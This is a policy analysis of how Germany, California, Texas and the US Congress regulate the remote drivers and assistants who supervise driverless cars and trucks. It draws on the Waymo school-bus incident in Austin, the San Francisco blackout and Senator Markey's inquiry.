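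Trials of driverless systems reveal little about remote supervision because a test permit requires the technical supervisor to be on site and monitor the vehicle permanently. That job is much more like the Uber safety driver's than that of the person in the blocked-lane example, but Germany uses the same title for the on-site and remote jobs. A company could run a trial for years without finding out how well one supervisor in a control room copes with several stopped vehicles. A supervisor injured on board also cannot rely on the keeper's liability without fault, because it does not cover people who are working on the vehicle's operation.

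Authorities and inspectors are still practising how to approve operating areas. AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) reported that on 9 June 2026 the TÜV-Verband, an association of technical inspection bodies, used a research car from the Technical University of Munich to simulate the test drive for approving an operating area in Berlin.

The federal government drew a sobering conclusion about the progress of autonomous driving in Germany, according to a Politico report summarised in *Verkehrsministerium sieht erhebliche Hürden für autonomes Fahren* (2026), which cited an evaluation by the transport minister. A commercial service needs vehicle approval, area approval, registration and a passenger transport licence. Kizilirmak, however, regards the long pilot phase as an understandable result of a system that deliberately puts proof of safety before rapid growth.

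### Are the requirements too high?

The best argument for requiring supervisors to have an engineering degree is that they must work out why a vehicle has stopped. Before they let it leave a minimal risk condition, they must investigate the cause and whether the stop was necessary, and document the result. If a defect caused the stop, someone has to drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. Telling a faulty sensor from a harmless false alarm requires technical knowledge. It is hard to see why supervisors need the degree to decide whether a car can safely go round a van blocking its lane, since an experienced bus driver would probably judge the traffic better.

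That argument supports having an engineer available, but only weakly supports making the engineer responsible for every release. The rule on helpers mostly solves the practical problem, since a company can hire a few engineers and many experienced transport workers. It may also put better-prepared people at the screens, because the ordinance expressly requires helpers to repeat their training every year but requires supervisors to complete only one course.

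Helpers make the role less clear. The act defines the supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and release its manoeuvres. A helper who does this work fits the definition, but the ordinance treats helpers as people whom the supervisor uses to fulfil the supervisor's own duties. If a helper releases a manoeuvre and the vehicle hits a cyclist, the helper may have been careless while the supervisor was in another room and knew nothing about it. The keeper is liable to the cyclist either way, but a prosecutor would have to work out whether the helper or the supervisor had failed in their duty. The more natural answer is the helper, who made the decision. The supervisor should answer for poor training or instructions, but not for each of the helper's decisions.

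DSLV, the freight forwarders' association, objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften* (2024) that the draft remote-driving rules would require vehicle keepers to train remote drivers themselves. It argued that forwarders, car-rental firms and car-sharing companies do not run driving schools and would generally be unable to set up training centres or employ instructors. According to an entry in the parliament's Lobbyregister, where interest groups declare what they are lobbying for, the draft's bureaucratic demands would probably keep forwarders from using the technology at all.

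The ministry kept the requirement that companies train their remote drivers themselves. One advantage is that the company, which profits from remote driving and pays for the crashes, cannot blame a training provider for an unprepared driver. But a small haulier could meet the same standard by sending its drivers to an approved school and remaining liable for the result. The ordinance favours companies large enough to train their own staff.

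## California's 2026 rules for remote drivers and remote assistants

Germany set qualifications for remote staff before it had many driverless vehicles, whereas in California the vehicles came first. According to the California State Assembly's hearing paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers. Throughout that time, the state had no separate rules for people who advised driverless cars without driving them.

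The California DMV adopted its rules for remote drivers and remote assistants on 28 April 2026, in two orders. One revises Article 3.7 of its regulations, which covers testing, and the other revises Article 3.8, which covers deployment, the stage at which a company may charge passengers.

### One role becomes two

The 2018 rules had a single remote role, the "remote operator", who had to hold the right class of licence, engage and monitor the vehicle from outside the driver's seat, and be able to talk to the people inside. Remote operators might also be able to drive the vehicle or bring it to a minimal risk condition, but the definition did not require it. The title could therefore apply both to someone driving a car remotely and to someone who could only watch it and talk to its passengers.

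California's 2026 rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver is anyone who performs part of the driving or the fallback in real time, "including real-time braking, steering, acceleration, and transmission shifting". A remote assistant may only advise the vehicle, give it new goals, or alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, autonomous vehicle companies objected that its earlier draft did not match industry standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. The department then aligned both definitions with J3016, the SAE standard that also contains the levels of automation. Shared terms are useful to a company that operates in several states. But SAE wrote J3016 to describe who performs which function, and the standard doesn't specify what qualifications a person needs to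 perform it safely.

The new definition of an assistant also leaves out monitoring, which had been part of the remote operator's job. Instead, the company must have a system that continuously monitors each driverless vehicle's status and communication link. This is more realistic, since nobody can watch 43 cars at once. It also means that when a car makes a mistake without sending a request for help, there may be no particular person who should have noticed.

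### What the rules require of each

The testing order from the California DMV contains the detailed requirements, and the California DMV's deployment order applies them to commercial service as well.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid for the type of vehicle, and held for three years | Any valid driving licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point of the listed kinds, no at-fault crash that hurt or killed anyone, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
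| Registration | A DMV permit in the driver's own name | The company keeps a record |
| Training | Certified by the company for each type of task | Certified by the company for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must explain how it assesses and reduces the risk | No requirement |
| Working hours | For heavy trucks, 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift | No requirement |
| Drug and alcohol testing | For heavy trucks | No requirement |
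| Stopping the vehicle | Must be able to immobilise it and bring it to a controlled stop | The same |

The Assembly's paper differs from the adopted text on two of these requirements. The text allows remote drivers one point on their licence, while the paper says they may have none. The text requires companies to tell the DMV who their drivers are, but for assistants it requires only that companies keep a list with each person's first name, licence number and place of issue. The paper says companies must tell the DMV who their assistants are. A stray clause requires companies to file a form when they remove an assistant from their permit, which would make sense only if the permit had listed the assistant.

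California treats remote drivers and remote assistants most alike in training. The company must teach both groups about the automated driving system, their tools and how to escalate a problem, and then test them on it. It may assign workers only the kinds of work it has certified them to do. For example, if it treats school buses and blocked lanes as different types of request, an assistant certified only for blocked lanes may not answer a question about a school bus.

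The gap is widest on fatigue. A remote driver of a heavy truck must follow the same hours limits as a driver in the cab and meet federal standards for commercial drivers. A remote driver of a robotaxi has no hours limit, although ordinary taxi and ride-hailing drivers in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day, according to the Assembly's paper. The rules don't address hours or fatigue for assistants, even those who advise trucks. It is hard to see why, since an assistant at the end of a very long shift can misread a camera image just as a driver can.

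The lighter licensing rules for assistants are easier to defend. If the software checks their advice, a two-year-old speeding ticket is weak evidence of whether they can do the job. However, assistants must also be able to stop a heavy truck in its lane, and the rules let them do so with an ordinary car licence. The lighter rules also give companies a reason to describe borderline work as assistance, and companies and their critics already disagree about what assistants do.

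Almost all of these duties fall on the company. The order forbids a manufacturer to let anyone work as a remote driver or assistant unless the conditions are met, so an assistant with an expired licence puts the employer in breach. The DMV may also restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if it finds that something an employee or contractor did made the operation unreasonably risky. One of the few rules about workers' own behaviour requires them to obey the police during a traffic stop or inspection and not to move the vehicle until an officer says they can.

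### Licences from abroad

The DMV accepts foreign driving licences, which weakens one of the checks on remote drivers. Companies must enrol these drivers in a programme through which the DMV tells an employer when a driver's record changes. The DMV can report only what is in its own records, so a conviction in another country is unlikely to appear.

California has since changed this for drivers through Senate Bill 1246, by Senator Dave Cortese, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary his office published before the governor signed the bill, lists a requirement that remote drivers work from the United States and hold an American licence. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law's stronger requirements for operator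 support begin in 2028.

The senator's summary mentions remote drivers but not remote assistants. Waymo's overseas workers are assistants, so a location rule that covered only drivers would not require Waymo to move their jobs.

### Delay and staffing

In California, a company that wants to test or deploy driverless vehicles must describe its remote assistance in a safety case, a structured argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the assistant. The company must also explain how it tested that the operation works despite the delay. California sets no limit on the delay, whereas Germany requires remote drivers to slow down if it exceeds 0.2 seconds.

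The DMV also requires a company to describe how it decides how many assistants to have available, but does not set a supervision ratio. This works only if someone at the DMV can recognise a poor staffing plan. The department may bring in outside experts to review a safety case. It asks the company to describe its evidence rather than submit all of it, which the department says may be "highly technical and voluminous".

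### Thirty seconds to answer an emergency call

The rules for emergencies come from Assembly Bill 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024 after San Francisco's public safety officials complained about robotaxis. As early as January 2023, the county's transportation authority wrote to state regulators about driverless cars that stopped in traffic, some apparently for hours. It thought most such stops went unreported because they happened late at night.

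The text, which a database of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), has applied to companies with driverless vehicles since 1 July 2026. It gives them four main duties:

- Telephone line: emergency officials must have a free number to call whenever a vehicle is on the road, and the company must pick up within 30 seconds.
- Voice link: an official standing near the vehicle must be able to reach remote staff through it, also within 30 seconds.
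- Avoidance areas: officials can send a message, known as emergency geofencing, that names an area. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave the area or stay out of it.
- Manual override: if someone at the scene can move the vehicle by hand, the company must let police and firefighters do so in an emergency and train them.

A company must certify that it complies before the DMV can renew its permit or let it expand into new conditions. Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice link and override rules, but the DMV requires a telephone line for them with the same 30-second limit.

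The law and the DMV's regulations differ on who must answer calls. The law requires a "remote human operator" who has situational awareness of all the autonomous vehicles on public roads and some power to act. The regulations accept "remote operations support personnel" who have situational awareness of the vehicle in question, a category that includes customer support and dispatchers. Someone in this category must be able to immobilise the vehicle or get it moved, but it need not be the person who answered. A company that followed only the regulations could use call-takers who had no driving licence and had to pass every request to a colleague. The law takes precedence, so a company would be unwise to rely on the regulations alone.

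Another weakness is the word "or" in the requirement that the operator be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as an official directs. Read literally, this lets a company comply even if its staff can only immobilise cars, which would not help when a stationary car is blocking a fire engine. A court would probably interpret the law in light of its purpose, but the legislature could have avoided the question by writing "and".

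### Would these rules have helped in the blackout?

When San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, the legislature had already passed Assembly Bill 1777, but companies did not have to comply with it for another six months. During the outage, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

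If Waymo had answered each of the dispatchers' 31 calls within 30 seconds, as the telephone rule requires, the dispatchers would have waited at most fifteen and a half minutes in total, less than a third of the 53 minutes they spent on hold during one call. A handful of people who did nothing else could have answered all 31 calls.

The dispatchers wanted the cars to move, and answering the phone quickly doesn't ensure that. An assistant who answers at once may still have to wait in a queue for a colleague's help, or may find that the car won't accept a new instruction. Waymo usually has about 70 assistants on duty. If that many had worked only on San Francisco that day, each would have had about 23 long stops to handle. Not every stop required an assistant, but many cars needed attention at the same time during the emergency. The 2026 rules require a company to explain how it decides how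 many assistants it needs, but not to have enough for an emergency like this one.

The geofencing rule addresses the problem more directly, because one message reaches the whole fleet. It would have given the city an official way to make the demand that the mayor had to make in person. The city has to prepare in advance, because a company has up to 30 business days to give officials what they need to start sending messages. The law sets a deadline for the company to issue the direction, but none for the cars to leave the area. Crossing dark junctions was what slowed Waymo's cars down, and a car already in a blackout has to cross more of them to leave, so the message is most useful for keeping other cars out.

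It is also unclear whether the DMV would have heard about most of these stops. Companies must now file monthly reports on vehicle immobilizations, but a stop counts as one only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. A car that waits five minutes at a dark signal for an assistant's reply and then drives on by itself does not seem to qualify. However, the reporting form suggests that such stops do count, because it lists a command from a remote assistant as one of the ways a car may have left the lane. The DMV should clarify whether they count, because long waits for advice are the best evidence of understaffing that it could collect. The form does include a good question about jams, which is whether several of the company's cars were immobilized within 50 meters of each other.

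Senate Bill 1246 deals with cars that remote staff cannot move. As the bill stood in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), companies would have to send "local incident technicians" to the scene, tell cities about fleetwide failures immediately, and ensure that remote staff could respond to every call at once. The committee's analysts doubted some of the details. The bill would have let companies hire technicians only from contractors with at least 50 technicians, although a small towing firm nearby might arrive sooner. Its definition of a fleetwide failure was so broad that emergency services could receive notices about trivial faults.

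Under the signed law, a company can now face a fine of up to $10,000 if its vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. This threshold is generous, because a robotaxi can do serious harm by holding up an ambulance for 29 minutes, and the fine would not apply.

### A notice to the company

Assembly Bill 1777 also addressed the problem that police had nobody to ticket in a driverless car. An officer can now issue the manufacturer a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, either by leaving it in the car with the registration papers or by giving it to a company representative who comes to the scene.

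The DMV's April 2026 regulations let officers issue notices from 1 July. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, gives the same date. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January 2026, but that cannot be right, because under the bill this part of the law took effect only once the DMV had issued regulations on the notices.

The company has to forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the car appeared to put people in danger. After a traffic stop, the officer does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on companies to report their own alleged violations. A company can lose its permit for failing to report a notice, but only if the DMV finds out that the notice existed.

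A notice carries no set penalty and creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company can contest it. At best, notices give the DMV data. Ten notices for the same illegal turn, for example, would show a software fault that ten separate fines might not fix. But the DMV has not said how many notices would lead it to act, so a company has little way of knowing what consequences another notice would have.

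The difference between driving and assisting also matters for these notices, because an officer can issue one only if the automated driving system was engaged. If a remote assistant wrongly tells a car that a light is green and the car goes through it, the system was driving, so the company gets a notice and the assistant gets nothing. If a remote driver steers the car through the same red light, it looks the same from the street, but the system is not driving and the notice does not apply. The officer would presumably have to ticket the remote driver, who may be hundreds of miles away.

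### The freeway restriction on Waymo

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that it restricted both the company's deployment and driverless testing permits. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the cars repeatedly driving into active construction zones, with incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back all traffic behind them.

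The DMV called this driving an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the department waits until it has finished investigating. The DMV must normally give 15 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a permit, but it can act against an imminent hazard immediately.

Until April 2026, the DMV could not have ordered such a limited restriction. The 2018 rules only allowed it to suspend or revoke a permit, and it was reluctant to do either. When cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after allegations that the company had presented video of the crash but paused it before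 the dragging, and Cruise never again carried passengers in California without a driver.

The 2026 rules allow penalties between these extremes. The DMV can reduce the number of cars, restrict them to certain hours, areas, weather or types of road, or require a person to be on board. The restriction on Waymo limits the type of road. A robotaxi that cannot recognise freeway construction may still be safe at 25 miles an hour in a city, so the DMV could address the danger without shutting down the entire service.

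The restriction rightly applies to the company's permits and does not penalise any remote worker. Assistants respond to requests from the software, and a car that fails to recognise a construction zone has no basis for requesting help with one. Even if an assistant had given bad advice, the DMV could not have revoked that person's permit, because assistants don't need one.

Waymo responded by pausing freeway trips throughout the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV's restriction was still in force on 18 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that it would remain until Waymo corrected the problems. Waymo must submit data that satisfy the DMV to have the restriction lifted, and it can also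 demand a hearing.

### Texas licenses the company and leaves its staff alone

Texas began to license driverless services only in 2026, under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025. A company now needs authorisation from the Texas DMV before it can carry passengers or goods commercially with nobody driving. It must declare, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and it must give the state a plan that explains to emergency crews how to deal with them. The law does not require remote assistants to have a particular licence, driving record or training, so the company decides who is fit to advise its cars. Texas is tougher in one respect, because a 2017 law made the owner of the automated driving system the vehicle's operator under traffic law, which lets police give that owner an ordinary ticket and fine.

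## The US Congress and the people who advise robotaxis and driverless trucks

No federal standard covers the people who advise driverless cars. The same assistant can therefore answer a question from a car in Los Angeles, where California's training rules for companies apply, and then one from a car in Austin, where no training rules apply. In 2026 members of Congress looked at this job twice, first in a senator's inquiry and then in a highway bill that would regulate remote staff for trucks.

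### Fourteen questions to seven companies

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked 14 questions about how often remote staff intervene, where they work, what licences they hold, how long signals take to reach them, and what stops them from working drunk or exhausted (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). All seven companies replied, and Markey's office published their letters in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

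Markey had compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, regulated professionals on the ground who agree a flight's route and altitude with its captain. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison in Waymo's letter. He wrote that dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas an assistant answers one request in seconds and returns to a pool. He is right that the work is paced differently, but the assistant's competence matters more, if anything, because the assistant has no trained captain to object to a bad plan and is helping software that often requests help because its confidence is low.

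None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles get help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, May Mobility thought they would mislead because companies count differently, and Tesla did not address the question. Waymo did say that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now, but that share could fall even if the total number of interactions rose.

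Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material. It has a point, since a car that asks often may just be cautious. But the company drives more than 4 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel, so small error rates add up. Suppose, for illustration, that its cars made one request every 100 miles, that one request in ten ended with an answer the car used, and that assistants got 1 percent of those answers wrong. That would be about 40 wrong answers a week. Whether that is a lot depends on how many of them the software catches, and a regulator would need all of these rates to judge.

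### What the staff may do, and from where

Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants abroad. About half of them work in two cities in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. The others work in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo tests its assistants on each type of request before they may answer it, retrains them every six months, and leaves collisions and dealings with the police to a senior team in the United States.

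The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, because the rules of the road differ. A test on school buses is probably a better check of whether someone can recognise an American school bus than a general driving test. But an American licence is also useful because an American authority can suspend it, whereas only the company can withdraw its own certificate.

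Members of both parties were concerned about the use of overseas staff. Two weeks after Markey's letters, Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the transportation secretary to investigate the practice (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Bot Auto, a driverless truck company in Houston, later promised to keep its remote assistants in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

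Tesla's remote staff, who all work in Texas and California, can do more than any other company's. If every other measure has failed, they may take direct control of a car that is moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla allows this so that a car in a bad position can get out of the way without waiting for a firefighter or a recovery crew.

Waymo says that nobody can drive its cars remotely, but it has built a tool that lets staff do something hard to tell apart from very slow driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker in the United States could prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo wrote that it had never used the tool outside training.

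### How far a car travels during the delay

Markey's office also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. Waymo's figures are medians. The distances are how far a vehicle goes during the latency at 30 miles an hour (48 km/h).

| Connection | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 | 1.3–1.9 |
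| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 6.7 |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 | 2.0 |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 | 3.4 |
| Nuro | 200 | 2.7 |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 | 4.0 |
| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 | 1.1 |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 4.5 |

Delay affects remote driving twice, because the picture reaches the driver late and the command to brake then takes time to get back. If someone in the Philippines drove a Waymo car over a connection that was equally slow in both directions, the car would start to brake for a child at least half a second late. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 6.7 metres in half a second, and the driver's own reaction time would add to that distance. Germany requires remote drivers to slow down if the total delay in both directions exceeds 0.2 seconds. Of the usual delays in the table, only May Mobility's shortest would meet that limit.

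Delay matters much less for advice, because the software keeps driving while it waits and can brake without permission. A car that has already stopped travels no distance during the delay, but its surroundings can still change. A cyclist at 15 miles an hour covers 1.7 metres in a quarter of a second, so the software has to check the road again before it acts on an answer.

The assistant also takes far longer to think than the signal takes to travel. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", and the wait gets much longer when requests pile up, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Hiring more assistants could save minutes on a bad day, while moving Waymo's overseas jobs to Arizona would save a tenth of a second each way.

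Markey's office conceded that no research or federal standard has identified a delay that makes remote assistance dangerous. The research it cited, on a lag of 300 milliseconds, concerns remote driving. The most important gap in the companies' answers is therefore Tesla's, because Tesla lets its staff drive its cars remotely and gave no figure for delay. Aurora gave no figure either, but its staff cannot drive its trucks. Tesla's speed cap of 10 miles an hour limits the danger, because a car at that speed travels about 2.2 metres in half a second.

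### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles drove past on the bus's side of the road.

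The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited, a fourth vehicle overtook it and passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In an example from Waymo's letter, an assistant suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car waits to take it because a cyclist is about to cross. The software can catch that kind of error because it compares the path with what its sensors detect. In Austin, the car requested a fact that it had not determined itself, so it had little to compare the answer with. If the road beside the bus was clear, a check for collisions would not have detected a problem.

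The companies' assurance may well hold for advice that would send a car into something it can detect. It failed for advice about what an object was and whether the law required the car to stop. This exception is serious because the sensors may not detect a child about to run out from in front of a bus until it is too late, which is why the law makes drivers wait.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture. The NTSB had already reported that the assistant was in Michigan, so the case gives little support to the argument against overseas staff. A slow connection is also unlikely to explain the error, since the car had been standing there long enough for four other vehicles to pass. The wording of the question put to the assistant may have contributed, because it combines two questions, and "No" could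 mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. By the time Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The illegal passes continued after the recall, which was a software update for 3,067 cars. The Oltorf Street incident came a month later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported one more on 25 March.

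In one question, Markey asked for every recorded crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Waymo replied on 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident, that such records were confidential business information. Two weeks later, the NTSB made public what the remote assistant in Austin had answered. Motional replied that it had had no such crash or near miss.

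### Koopman's six roles

The companies say that remote assistants do not drive and that the software is always in charge. They base this largely on a best-practice document that a consortium of autonomous vehicle companies published in 2023, under which remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the dynamic driving task. Aurora led the work on the definitions. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the document. The audit is useful evidence about Waymo's training and procedures, but because it used the industry's own definition, it cannot show whether that definition correctly separates assistance from driving.

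In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman divides people's work with these systems into six roles, each of which a person can perform on site or remotely. He argues that "driver or assistant?" is the wrong question.

| Role | What the person does | Remote example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the driving | Steering a car from a desk |
| Supervisor | Watches, and intervenes without waiting for a request | Following a video feed with an emergency stop button |
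| Decider | Answers a specific question from the system | Telling a car whether a traffic light is red |
| Responder | Solves an open-ended problem after something has gone wrong | Working out how to free a stuck car |
| Standby | Stays alert enough to take on another role in time | Waiting in a pool for the next request |
| Maintainer | Keeps the equipment fit to run | Diagnosing a fault during a trip |

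The assistant in Michigan was a decider. Waymo's senior team is made up mostly of responders, and a Tesla employee who takes control of a car becomes an operator until they give control back.

Koopman argues that deciders should be held responsible. There was no point in asking unless a different answer would have changed what the car did, and if it would have, the person who answered influenced the driving and had a duty to take reasonable care. Waymo's best reply is that its cars often ask as an extra precaution, even when they are confident enough to proceed, and usually resolve the matter before the answer arrives. This shows that many answers make no difference, but in Austin the car stood still until it got an answer and then acted on it.

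Koopman also calls it "accountability laundering" to say that the computer is responsible, because a computer is not a legal person and owes other road users no duty of care. That objection is fair when a company says only that the computer is responsible. It is much weaker where the law makes a company responsible for the computer's driving, as Texas law does and Britain's Act will.

A worker who gives one answer is responsible for much less than the whole drive, and Koopman does not claim otherwise. He would hold the employer accountable alongside the worker, and he thinks it unjust to blame staff for mistakes that a badly designed operation makes inevitable. Elish made the same point about moral crumple zones. If the assistant in Michigan had a poor image or misread an ambiguous question, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen and the question. Koopman adds that victims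 should be compensated without first having to work out whether a person or a product failed.

Koopman's scheme would let regulators write rules for the task instead of the job title. For example, people who supervise need limits on how long they watch, and people who make decisions need testing on the questions they will get. California's two categories, remote driver and remote assistant, are easier to administer because a person may switch between Koopman's roles several times an hour. But a company can already manage these switches in its own software. Waymo, for example, blocks assistants from using tools it has not certified them for.

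### Remote staff for driverless trucks

The most detailed federal proposal on remote staff is part of a highway funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870). *The BUILD America 250 Act*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the bill's automated driving provisions cover commercial vehicles, chiefly those of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The bill would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers for these vehicles to work in the United States. Most robotaxis weigh less than 10,001 pounds, so Waymo's robotaxi assistants could stay in the Philippines.

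The bill would also require remote staff to hold a commercial driving licence and count time spent monitoring an automated truck as driving time under the federal limits on working hours. The second rule is consistent with Mackworth's finding that people struggle to keep watching even when nothing happens.

According to Aurora's letter, its assistants need only an ordinary driving licence and work 12-hour shifts, day or night. If all their time at the desk counted as driving, the 11-hour limit for truck drivers would require Aurora to include at least an hour of breaks in each shift. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of seven and three quarter hours, with ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked.

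But it is unclear whether these rules would apply to Aurora's assistants. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) quotes the bill as referring to assistants "performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task". Aurora maintains that its assistants perform no part of that task, though Koopman would disagree. Sidley's lawyers read the licensing rule as covering remote assistants in general. If Congress passes this wording without settling whether assistants drive, the answer to that old question will determine who needs a truck licence.

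Accounts of the supervision ratio also differ. *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the text before the committee vote would have required the Department of Transportation to cap the number of vehicles per remote assistant or dispatcher. Peters and colleagues describe a weaker provision in the version the committee approved. An 18-member advisory committee from industry, labour, law enforcement and other groups would recommend how many vehicles one person can be responsible for "without reducing the level of public safety", and a rule might follow.

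Starting with a study is defensible because nobody outside the companies has the data to choose a number. The committee would therefore need the figures on requests and response times that the seven companies refused to give Markey.

The bill is clearer on liability. At levels 4 and 5, the manufacturer must "assume and observe duties otherwise applicable to a human driver" that relate to real-time driving. According to Cannon, these duties apply while the system is driving within its operational design domain, and also if the truck fails to detect that it has left that domain or fails to reach a minimal risk condition. So a manufacturer could not avoid liability by arguing that its truck should not have been driving in snow.

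Suppose a driverless truck sent an assistant the same question as in the Austin case, got the same wrong answer and passed the bus. The manufacturer would be responsible for the pass as a driver would be, and an injured child's family would not first have to prove whether the software or the assistant was at fault. The summaries mention no rule for dividing the cost if the assistant works for a haulage company rather than the manufacturer. The two companies could settle that by contract, as Koopman recommends.

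The bill would require a level 3 truck to have someone in the driver's seat, and any automated commercial vehicle that mainly carries children, or that carries hazardous materials, to have a human operator inside. For everything else, manufacturers would certify that they had a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Sidley's lawyers point out that banning driverless school buses could make children less safe if the buses had met that standard. But a bus driver also keeps order and gets children out in a fire, which a safety case about driving may not cover.

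California's rules for the remote drivers of heavy trucks would probably stay in force under the bill, at least at first. The federal truck safety agency could strike down a stricter state rule only after finding that the rule had no safety benefit, conflicted with federal regulations or unreasonably burdened interstate commerce. The agency already has this power over ordinary trucks and has rarely used it. Don Burnette, who runs the driverless truck company Kodiak AI, therefore overstated the bill's effect when he told Cannon that it would replace a patchwork of state rules with a single federal standard.

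### What became of the bills

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) approved H.R. 8870 by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. The full House has not passed it, despite the title of Peters and colleagues' summary. In July the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, postponed a floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*), although the existing highway law was due to expire on 30 September. By 6 November the House had neither debated nor voted on the bill, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought it unlikely to do so in the fewer than 20 working days left.

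Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The truck provisions may return, because Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee from January, wants to base a new bill on H.R. 8870. Davis, whose organisation campaigns on transport policy, would rather start again, but his complaint is about how the bill spends highway money, not about automated trucks.

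A separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), covers robotaxis and is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A subcommittee considered it early in 2026. By June, the two parties on the full committee had not agreed on it, and the committee had advanced a different motor vehicle bill with no major provisions on automated driving. The SELF DRIVE Act will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

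Senator Markey published his findings on 31 March and announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He was also drafting a bill that would set standards for where these staff work, what qualifications they need, how much delay the connection may have and what companies must report. The reporting rule would probably achieve the most, since the other three standards are hard to set well without data.

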